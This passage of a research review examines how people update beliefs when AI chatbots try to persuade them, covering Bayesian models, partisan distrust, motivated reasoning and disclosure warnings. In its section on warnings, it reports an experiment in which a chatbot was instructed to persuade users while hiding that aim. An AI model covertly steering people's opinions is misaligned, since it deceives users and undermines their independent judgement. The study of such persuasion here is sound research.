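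*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the best-known support for the older view that evidence drives opposed groups further apart. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Afterwards, both groups reported that their original views had grown stronger. But every student read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the result relied on students' own accounts of how their views had changed.

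Guess and Coppock obtained the original materials and redesigned the experiment. They randomly assigned 686 people to one of six pairs of reports, some finding that the death penalty deters crime, some finding the opposite and some inconclusive. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved towards the evidence. In each group, reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale.

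According to corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the same change of reports moved support for the death penalty itself by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. Perhaps many opponents object to executions on moral grounds and would do so even if executions deterred crime. If so, a study that measured only support would have made them seem to have ignored evidence that they had in fact taken in.

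In Guess and Coppock's experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were individually distinguishable from zero. They point out that a group's average can rise even if some of its members move the other way, so they can't rule out backlash in individuals. They also describe Wood and Porter's attempt to reproduce an earlier finding that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Only one of the 36 versions of that experiment produced the effect.

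A larger study of political advertising had similar results. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, with 34,000 people, on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. The control group watched an advertisement for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points.

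Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved by similarly small amounts. This is good evidence that the tiny average isn't the result of large movements in opposite directions cancelling out, but weaker evidence that the groups moved equally. The estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.035 points, with a standard error just as large. Democrats could have moved twice as far as Republicans without the experiments detecting it.

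Weak messages tend to move Bayesians with different priors by similar amounts. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a Bayesian who starts at 10% gains 1.8 points and one who starts at 90% gains 1.5, a difference that few experiments could detect. With a ratio of 3, the gains are 15 and 6.4 points. Chatbots that move people by ten points or more are therefore a harder test of parallel updating than a 30-second advertisement. So far, their results fit the weak form of parallel updating but not the strong form, because opponents have moved towards the chatbot's position and have moved further than other people.

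Political scientists also disagree about whether Bayesians would keep moving in parallel over the long run. As Coppock recounts, Bartels took parallel movement as a sign of partisan bias, because people who keep seeing the same evidence should eventually agree. For example, after four pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, people who began at 10% and 90% would be at 90% and 99.9%, narrowing the gap from 80 points to 10. Bullock replied that this convergence depends on the truth staying the same. The merits of a political party can change, so new evidence may be about something different from the old evidence.

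### How reasonable people can drift apart

Even perfect Bayesians can update their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when this should happen. It can happen because people who agree about the evidence may hold different background beliefs about what it indicates.

Suppose that crime has been rising in a town, which hires more police officers. A year later, recorded crime is up again. Ana and Ben are asking whether the new officers made the town safer. They agree on how likely a rise in recorded crime would be in each of four situations:

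| | Officers made the town safer | Officers made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most crime used to go unreported | 80% | 20% |
| Victims already reported most crime | 20% | 80% |

In the top row, effective officers uncover crimes that nobody used to record. In the bottom row, they prevent crimes, so fewer are recorded.

Ana starts out 70% confident that the officers helped, and she is 90% sure that most crime used to go unreported. For her, the chance of a rise is 74% if the officers helped (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and 26% if they didn't. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 2.8, which raises her confidence to 87%. Ben starts out 30% confident and thinks there is only a 10% chance that most crime went unreported. His likelihood ratio is the inverse of hers, about 0.35, which lowers his confidence to 13%. Both have updated correctly, but the same statistic has widened the gap between them from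 40 points to 74.

Ben could still be persuaded. If a survey of crime victims convinced him that most crime had gone unreported, his likelihood ratio would be 4 and his confidence 63%. An advertisement that repeated the crime figures would only push him further away, whereas a chatbot could ask why he distrusts them and address his reason. This may be one advantage of conversation over a fixed message.

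In their experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people tended to update in the directions their analysis predicted. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, they found that divergence was relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered. Coppock describes a related theory by Benoît and Dubra, in which some people have extra information that affects how they interpret the evidence. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), the philosopher Endre Begby also argues that polarisation need not involve individual irrationality, but accepts that the echo chambers it helps create can be bad for a group's collective reasoning. Belief change can therefore be harmful even if everyone involved reasons well.

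Standard Bayesian theory can justify only some of this polarisation. Before Ana sees the crime figures, she can't expect them to make her more confident on average. She thought a rise in recorded crime was about 60% likely and would take her to 87%, while a fall was about 40% likely and would take her to 45%. The average of 87% and 45%, weighted by those chances, is her original 70%. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) points out that standard Bayesian assumptions therefore make it irrational to polarise in a way that one can predict, whatever one's background beliefs. Dorst thinks people who do so can still be rational, and that the standard assumptions should be dropped.

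A Bayesian who knows that a chatbot will argue for one side expects to hear good arguments for it, and should move towards that side only if the arguments are better than expected. If their expectations were accurate, a group of Bayesians who had been warned of the chatbot's aim would not move on average. The warned participants in *Just the Facts* changed their minds anyway. They may have underestimated how good the AI's evidence would be, or failed to discount it as a Bayesian would.

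### Can any change of mind be called Bayesian?

The main objection to Bayesian accounts of persuasion is that they can fit almost anything. Coppock gives the example of climate sceptics who read a report that the earth is warming. They begin by giving climate change a 1% chance of being real, and they think the chance that scientists would publish such a report is 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't. If they apply Bayes' rule correctly, their belief rises only from 1% to 1.01%.

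With other likelihoods, the same report could move the audience by any amount in either direction. If a researcher chooses the likelihoods after seeing the result, every result between −100 and +100 points is consistent with Bayesian updating, so no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

One remedy is to rule out some likelihoods, for instance by assuming that nobody treats an argument for a claim as evidence against it. Backlash would then refute the theory only in that restricted form, and Ben shows that a sensible person can break the restriction. For the same reason, Coppock concludes from parallel updating only that, if people are Bayesians, they interpret evidence in similar ways.

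A better remedy is to measure people's priors and their trust in the evidence before they see it. Researchers could ask someone how likely a traffic charge is to work, how likely a trial would be to report less traffic if the charge works, and how likely it would be to report less traffic if the charge doesn't work. Someone who answers 30%, 60% and 20% should become 56% confident that the charge works after reading that the trial reported less traffic. If their confidence rises only to 35%, Bayes' rule and their stated beliefs can't explain why it rose so little. Researchers need to ask beforehand because people who have already seen an unwelcome result can lower their trust in the evidence in response.

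Coppock describes an experiment on language by Frank and Goodman that comes close to this design. They randomly divided people into three groups and asked one for priors, one for likelihoods and one for final judgements about what a speaker meant. The product of the first two groups' answers closely matched the third group's. In older experiments, researchers told people how many red and blue balls were in each of two urns, drew some balls and asked which urn they came from. The likelihoods were therefore known, and people consistently changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required.

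A more flexible formula can describe such departures. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use one called Grether's α-β model to make AI systems imitate different kinds of decision-maker. For a claim that is either true or false, it amounts to:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. When β is less than 1, people underreact to evidence. If β is 0.5, for example, a likelihood ratio of 3 moves an undecided person to 63% instead of 75%. When α is less than 1, people give too little weight to what they believed before. An experiment that measured priors and likelihoods in advance could estimate α and β, though careless first answers would make α look too low, for the same reason that they cause regression to the mean.

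### Following belief through a conversation

Most chatbot experiments ask for opinions only before and after the conversation, so they can't show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked for them after every message from the AI. In one part of the study, 84 Americans had four-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 about the claim "Social media are making people stupid". They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the AI argued for the claim if they began at 50 or below and against it if they began higher.

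The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average. The 40 in the other group moved a long way early on, then moved partly back, ending about 44 points closer. The average across both groups is about 23 points, which doesn't describe either group well.

A simple Bayesian model doesn't predict the second group's path. Suppose someone begins at 80% and hears four independent arguments against the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Their belief would fall to 57%, then 31%, 13% and 5%. If the AI only repeated its first argument, their belief would fall to 57% and stay there, because a repeated argument is not new evidence. In neither case would it drift back up. Participants may have thought of their own counterarguments, or some may have overreacted to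 the first message. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that being asked for a rating so often may also have affected participants' answers.

People who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved. This may simply be because they had more room to fall, since most participants began above 50 and the AI therefore argued against the claim. Those who began highest were also the most likely to drift down without any persuasion, and these 84 people had no control group of their own. The pattern therefore may not show that priors decide how far people move.

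The division into two groups also calls for caution, because the method sorts people into however many groups it is set to find, and the researchers chose two. Moore and colleagues note that the groups differ mainly in how much people moved overall, and they call their findings provisional. The participants may range continuously from stubborn to persuadable rather than being two kinds of people.

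## Partisan identity and trust in the source

When a Republican hardly changes their view after talking with a chatbot that favours the Democrats, party can contribute to that result in at least four ways. Republicans and Democrats tend to start with different beliefs, and party can also affect how far people trust the chatbot, whether they want it to be wrong, and what they are willing to say in a survey. The same persuasion score can therefore imply different levels of persuasion risk, depending on which of these produced it.

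### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a chatbot tells Carl, a Republican, that a Democratic governor's policies cut crime, and cites figures showing that crime fell. Such figures would appear 60% of the time if the policies worked and 20% of the time if they didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In a survey afterwards, Carl puts the chance that the policies worked at 13%.

Carl may have started with a low prior. Supporters of different parties often know different people and follow different news, so they can disagree before they read anything from the chatbot. If Carl began at just under 5%, giving full weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would bring him to 13%.

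He may also distrust the source, expecting it to favour one side whatever the facts are. Suppose he began at 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot would find favourable figures whether or not the policies worked. He then puts the chance of seeing such figures at 80% if the policies worked and 60% if they didn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.33, so he ends at 13% instead of 25%.

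Directional motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's side rather than by its strength. According to *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025), it leads people to dismiss information that conflicts with their attitudes and uncritically accept information that fits them. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) models a motivated person as someone who acts as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for whatever they would like to be true. If Carl's dislike of the governor counts as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4/9, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, and he again ends at 13%.

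Finally, Carl may be using his survey answer to support his side instead of reporting what he believes, which is called expressive responding. He may have privately moved from 10% to 25% but say 13% because he doesn't want to give a Democrat the credit.

| Explanation | Belief before | Likelihood ratio applied | Belief after | Survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior | Just under 5% | 3 | 13% | 13% |
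| Distrust of the source | 10% | 1.33 | 13% | 13% |
| Directional motive | 10% | 3 × 4/9 = 1.33 | 13% | 13% |
| Expressive responding | 10% | 3 | 25% | 13% |

Asking Carl for his opinion before the conversation would reveal the low prior, but it would not distinguish between the other three explanations. If Carl distrusts the chatbot, the same figures from a Republican sheriff might persuade him. If he has a strong motive to reject the figures, the sheriff might not persuade him either. If he is only answering expressively, the chatbot has already changed his mind and the survey has failed to measure the change.

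### Why partisans' reactions don't reveal a motive

Many experiments have tried to show motivated reasoning by comparing how partisans react to welcome and unwelcome information. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to all participants but vary whether the study reached a politically welcome conclusion. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information.

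Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs change more than the motive. Suppose that Democrats rate a study more highly when it finds that gun laws reduce murders than when it finds the opposite. They may want the first result to be true, but anyone who already had good reason to believe it should also suspect a study that contradicts it, just as they would suspect a bathroom scale that showed them 20 kilos heavier than yesterday. Party endorsements have a similar problem, because a Republican who usually agrees with Republican politicians can reasonably treat their support for an unfamiliar policy as a sign that it is a good one.

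Druckman and McGrath reached the same conclusion about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Measuring priors doesn't solve this problem, because two people with the same 10% prior may have different reasons to trust or distrust a climate scientist.

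Ditto (2019) defends the older experiments in a reply to critics of a meta-analysis of partisan bias. He says that he and his co-authors chose the studies least vulnerable to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias. Choosing those studies helps his case, but a Bayesian explanation may still apply to them. The appeal to what most people think is weaker, because the dispute is about whether a natural reading of these results is mistaken.

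Carl's low prior may itself result from years of wishful thinking. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, draw on earlier work by Little to point out that a motive affecting only people's priors is nearly impossible for any experiment to detect. Someone with such a prior reacts to new evidence exactly like a Bayesian who formed the same prior without that motive. Experiments can therefore test whether motives distort how people handle new information, but not whether motives helped form their existing opinions.

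### News that should teach a Bayesian nothing

Thaler gave about 1,000 Americans a message that a Bayesian would ignore but a partisan would like or dislike. They took part in 2018 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

1. Participants answered a factual question with a number. One question said that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.
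2. A computer chose one of two sources at random. "True News" always told the truth and "Fake News" never did.
3. The source told participants that the right answer was greater than or less than their guess, but they didn't learn which source it was.
4. Participants rated the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect "greater than" half the time from either source. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither message should change how much they trust the source, whatever their prior. This is also true of people who underreact to evidence, because the message gives them no evidence about the source.

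Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider for people who felt more strongly about the parties. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust was between these two levels. A replication a year later with new participants had similar results.

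Average trust was about 57%, so a 9-point gap means roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 would make the same difference, moving an undecided person from 50% to 59%. The motive therefore had a real but modest effect, which could cancel out a weak argument but not a very strong one.

The design assumes that people's first guess is the true midpoint of their beliefs. If people answered hastily and then thought harder when the message appeared, their real midpoint might have moved towards their party's view, which would make welcome messages seem more likely to be true. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer thinking about welcome messages (14.6 seconds, versus 14.8 for unwelcome ones), but time is only a rough measure of thought.

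The name "Fake News" could also have misled people. Anyone who took it to mean a source hostile to their party would have had good reason to think that a message that favored their party came from True News. Further checks suggest that this misreading can't explain the main result, though Thaler acknowledges that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some people read the name that way.

Little and Nunnari object that such messages are unrealistic. Real news doesn't tell people that the truth lies above or below their best guess, and a chatbot's arguments do contain evidence. The experiment shows that partisan motives can affect trust when people have no other basis for judging a message, but not how much those motives matter when people also have evidence to consider.

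### Evaluating and arguing

Little and Nunnari showed people real political information and varied the order. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion regardless of the order, but a motivated person may not, because knowing early on which party supports a policy can affect how much attention they pay to the arguments that follow.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers could therefore truthfully show participants either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason to vote for or against the measure, either before or after seeing the endorsements.

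An endorsement from a person's own party, rather than the other party, raised their stated chance of voting for a measure by about 12 percentage points. A favourable reason, rather than an unfavourable one, raised it by only about 5.5 points. People also rated the quality of reasons that matched their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Showing the endorsements first did not increase their influence, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about one point. The other results may therefore not show bias, though older studies might have treated them as evidence of it.

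In the second experiment, another 1,500 people wrote an argument for or against each of three measures, with a bonus for the more persuasive argument. A computer chose their side, and they learned it either before or after reading the same kind of information. Those who learned their side afterwards were about 7 points more favourable to a measure when arguing for it than when arguing against it. Among those who knew their side in advance, the gap was about 12 points. The order made a difference this time, which suggests that having a case to make changed how people read the information.

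Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a valid test must experimentally change the motive itself, and that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari come close. They randomly varied a motive, but it was the wish to win an argument, not loyalty to a party.

The researchers' failure to find partisan bias may also apply only to policies without a strong party label. The result could be different for abortion, but they couldn't credibly swap the parties' positions on it. The test also would not detect motivated reasoning if people reconsidered the reasons after learning who supported the measure.

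If arguing triggers motivated reasoning, chatbots may provoke more of it than leaflets, because a conversation gives people a chance to defend their views. Participants in persuasion experiments often start by writing down their opinion and their reasons for it, which might have the same effect.

### Paying people to say what they believe

Researchers can test for expressive responding by paying a random half of participants for correct answers. If the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to a factual question is 20 points without payment and 12 with it, payment removed 8 points of apparent disagreement. Some of that drop may come from people thinking harder to earn the money, rather than from people giving up insincere answers. The method doesn't work for questions with no correct answer, such as "Do you support a sugar tax?", and most chatbot experiments ask questions of this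 kind.

Thaler paid everyone, so the experiment can't show how much payment reduced the gap, but a 9-point gap remained. Each answer earned points towards a chance of winning $10, and people maximised their expected points by being honest. But the incentive to be honest was small. Under the scoring rule, someone who thought the two sources equally likely could expect 75 points for saying so and 74 for giving the message a 6 in 10 chance of being true. That one-point loss was worth at most about one cent. Thaler also cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues suggesting that people will give up money in an experiment to make a political statement.

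The experiment therefore included another check, in which half the participants could revise their guess after seeing the message. They followed welcome messages more readily than unwelcome ones. Thaler argues that people who were merely showing support for their party would already have done so in their first guess and had no reason to move further. This is fairly persuasive, but someone who had just called a message true might have felt obliged to follow it.

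Little and Nunnari also paid participants for accurately estimating how many others would vote for a measure. In the arguing experiment, learning their side early affected these estimates about half as much as it affected participants' own voting intentions. This suggests that arguing changed what people believed as well as what they said. It doesn't mean that the other half of the effect on voting intentions was insincere, because the two questions are different.

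### Telling people that the chatbot is against their party

Few Americans have firm views about which party AI systems favour, but politicians have begun telling them that AI is biased. President Trump has called AI "woke", while some Democrats point to racial and gender bias in its output. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such accusations affect AI's ability to persuade people.

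The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. In three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade each participant of the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct this. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of this group, the message also described political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

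With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan message, it fell by 0.86 points, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder version reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general statement about bias made no detectable difference. With no message, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% with the stronger message.

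The warning may have reduced the chatbot's effect by more than 28%. Participants had to agree at least moderately with a mistaken belief to take part, so some of the 1.20-point fall may be regression to the mean, which a warning wouldn't prevent. If regression accounted for 0.2 points in both groups, the warning would have reduced the chatbot's own effect by 34%, from 1.00 to 0.66 points.

Discounting a source that leans against one's side can be sensible. Carl did this when he lowered the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.33. The messages were factually accurate, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful. The weakening was not detectably greater among strong partisans or people who felt hostile towards the other party, although one might expect it to be if party feeling were the cause.

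Other results are harder to explain as people sensibly giving less weight to a source they distrust. The researchers used another AI model to compare transcripts and found that people who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more. They take this as a sign of directional motivated reasoning. It could be, but careful people also question a source more when they distrust it.

The better evidence of bias in people's responses comes from those whose mistaken belief went against their own party's position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. A left-leaning source has no obvious reason to make that argument, so a Bayesian should find it more convincing after learning about the lean. Yet the partisan messages weakened persuasion among such people too. They may have been defending their side against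 a hostile source without considering what it was arguing, or they may have concluded that a slanted chatbot is unreliable about everything. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in neither case would people be carefully matching their distrust to the chatbot's slant.

Partisans don't always reject a source so broadly. In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of an article that was attributed to CNN, attributed to Fox News or given no source, and they did not judge it by the label alone.

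### Warnings that don't mention a party

Warnings in two later studies weakened persuasion more than this without accusing the chatbot of favouring either party. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, to test the idea behind a European Union rule that began to apply in August 2026. Others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

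Opinions moved 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed to reduce persuasion because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The 12.6 points are not typical, because the researchers had chosen issues on which chatbots were already known to be persuasive. However, the instructions weakened persuasion on both the more and the less persuadable issues.

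Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a short, general warning that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that the AI may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48%. In one experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

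| What people learned beforehand | Reduction in opinion change |
|---|---|
| AI can be biased despite efforts to correct it | None detected |
| They are talking to an AI | None detected |
| ChatGPT leans against their party (milder version) | 23% |
| ChatGPT leans against their party (stronger version) | 28% |
| AI can be instructed to persuade or manipulate | 46% |
| This chatbot's persuasive goal and secret instructions | About 50% |

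The percentages come from studies of different topics, chatbots and countries, so they don't prove that a warning about intent works better than one about party. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, which DiGiuseppe and Robison studied. In *Just the Facts*, which dealt with conspiracy theories, disclosing the AI's intent had no detectable effect, though the estimate was imprecise.

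Still, these results suggest that party loyalty isn't always the reason a warning weakens persuasion. People who learn that someone is using a chatbot to persuade them become more resistant even if nobody mentions a party. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of this disclosure depended on how much people supported the policy beforehand. This looks more like a general loss of trust than a defence of particular opinions. However, participants had also learned that the chatbot was hiding its purpose, and that may have caused their resistance.

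### Recording party, perceived slant and trust

Researchers who record only participants' party can mistake the effect of a chatbot's reputation for a trait of its audience. For example, a chatbot might move both Democrats and Republicans by 10 points if they think it is neutral and by 6 if they think it is against their party. If 20% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans think it is against them, Democrats will move 9.2 points on average and Republicans 8. Republicans will look harder to persuade, but only because more of them think the chatbot is against them. If a campaign against "woke AI" raises the share of Republicans who think so to 90%, the same chatbot will move Republicans 6.4 points on average.

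Without any message, Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their party. When the researchers told people in each party that ChatGPT was biased against their side, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A persuasion score measured while most people think chatbots are neutral may therefore overstate how persuasive the same models will be after a few more years of political argument about AI.

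Evaluations need a separate question about general trust in AI, because it can stay the same while trust in a particular conversation falls sharply. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested cut persuasion roughly in half, but lowered general trust in AI by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points out of 100. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that general trust in AI affected how much their partisan messages weakened persuasion. An evaluation that used general trust as a proxy for perceived slant would have missed most of what happened in both studies.

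DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about ChatGPT's slant after the conversation, when someone annoyed at losing an argument might call it biased for that reason. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but may prompt people to think about bias. People who already think a chatbot is biased also differ from others in many ways, so measuring the effect of the perception itself requires randomly assigning information about the chatbot's slant, as this experiment did with its messages.

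If Republicans and Democrats still react differently after researchers account for priors, perceived slant and trust, the remaining gap may reflect a directional motive, expressive responding, or different background beliefs about what the evidence means. Recording the three variables separately can keep researchers from mistaking distrust of the chatbot for bias, though it can't prove that partisans are biased.

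## Lazy thinking or partisan bias

People sometimes believe false claims that make their party look good. One explanation is directional motivated reasoning, in which they judge a claim by which side it helps. Another is lack of reflection, in which they don't stop to ask whether the claim is true. Psychologists have argued for years about which matters more, and the answer affects what to expect from AI persuasion. If partisans believe falsehoods mainly because they haven't thought about them, a chatbot with good evidence should be able to change their minds. If they use their intelligence to defend their side, evidence may have little effect, and clever people may be the hardest to persuade.

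### A skin cream and a gun ban

The biased account owes much to an experiment in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
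| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Someone who notices only that 223 is by far the largest number may conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream looked harmful at first glance, but comparing the percentages suggested that it helped.

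The remaining participants saw these numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Half of these tables, read correctly, suggested that the ban cut crime, and the other half that it increased crime. The researchers also measured participants' political outlook and their numeracy, or skill with numbers.

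Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of data. Numerate participants did better than others when the table was about skin cream, but when it was about guns, answers split along political lines. Participants with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and those with high numeracy were about 45 points more likely. The researchers concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer their side prefers.

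This could happen if people check only the answers they dislike. If a numerate supporter of gun control glances at the table and thinks the ban failed, they have a reason to work out the percentages, but if they think it worked, they can stop there. Someone who can't do the arithmetic keeps their first impression either way. So the experiment may show a combination of bias and laziness, in which people stop thinking once they have an answer they like. As in other experiments of this kind, people might also check an answer because it contradicts their prior beliefs, rather than because they dislike it.

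Attempts to repeat the experiment have found better support for the bias itself than for the claim that it grows with numerical ability. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor and colleagues (2020) gave 746 people a version about immigration. Participants again did worse when the right answer was unwelcome, but numerate people were no more polarised than the rest. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) also failed to confirm the link with numerical ability.

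### Fake headlines and the price of a ball

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures how readily people question the first answer that comes to mind. In one item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

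Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, tested whether people who think more are better or worse at spotting fake news. In January 2017, they showed 802 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Some headlines were pro-Democratic, some were pro-Republican and some weren't political. One false headline said that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night and had got physical with two campaign aides. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, then took a seven-question version of the reflection test. A second study showed about 2,600 participants 12 true and 12 false political headlines.

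If thinking serves one's party, people with high scores on the test should be more inclined than others to believe false headlines that suit their side. The correlations ran the other way:

| Correlation between reflection score and belief | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, false headlines that suit Democrats | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Trump supporters, false headlines that suit Republicans | −0.08 | −0.14 |

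The −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero, but none of the four is positive. Reflective people were also better at discernment, or telling true headlines from false ones. The correlation between reflection and discernment was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, and it remained after controlling for age, gender, education and conservatism. Both correlations are modest. Even at 0.27, reflection scores account for only about 7% of the variation in discernment.

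Reflective people might judge headlines better because they know more, rather than because they stop to think. Excluding headlines that participants had seen before made little difference, which is weak evidence against this explanation. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) provides better evidence. Participants first judged headlines in a hurry while holding a pattern in memory, then judged them again with time to think. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones.

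Pennycook and Rand analysed each of the 44 political headlines from their studies and found that more reflective people were more sceptical of implausible headlines and more accepting of plausible ones, regardless of how well a headline suited their party. Much fake news is implausible because its authors write it to go viral, so a moment's thought is enough to expose it. This may explain why reflection helped with headlines when numeracy seemed to make matters worse with guns. But a chatbot's false claim may come with a believable statistic and a calm explanation, and thinking harder about it might not help.

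In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) tested a less obvious kind of misleading content: headlines that give heavily slanted accounts of real events. Across two studies with 1,973 Americans, analytic thinking again tended to be associated with better judgement, and was never associated with worse judgement. Slanted headlines are closer to what a persuasive chatbot might write, though a headline offers far less evidence than a ten-minute conversation.

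### Reminding people about accuracy

If people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about truth, reminding them to think about it should make them share fewer. In a typical accuracy-prompt experiment, researchers ask a random half of participants to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate. All participants then see a set of true and false headlines and say which they would share.

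Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of these experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. For example, if people would otherwise intend to share 30% of false headlines, they would intend to share 27% after a prompt.

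In *How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated an experiment with headlines about Covid-19. They found no effect among their first 701 participants, but after they recruited 882 more, the combined data showed a small improvement. Rathje and colleagues have also argued that the prompts do little or nothing for American conservatives, which would be evidence against the view that party doesn't matter.

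Experiments with accuracy prompts are weak evidence about belief because they measure what people would share. Someone can share a headline without believing it, or without having considered whether they believe it. The experiments suggest that people share some falsehoods they would reject if they stopped to think, but they don't show that inattention also explains people's firmest political beliefs.

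### Discernment and threshold

Pennycook and Rand also argued against partisan bias by pointing out that their participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their own party. If partisans believed whatever flattered their side, one might expect them to do worse on those headlines.

Critics replied that this comparison leaves out the most likely form of bias. Partisans could tell true claims from false ones equally well whichever side the claims favor, and still be more willing to believe the claims they welcome. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, proposed measuring this ability and this bias separately, with a method psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals.

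The method assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that true claims seem more plausible on average. The person accepts any claim whose plausibility is above some threshold. Two numbers then describe their judgements:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

- H is the share of true claims they accept.
- F is the share of false claims they accept.
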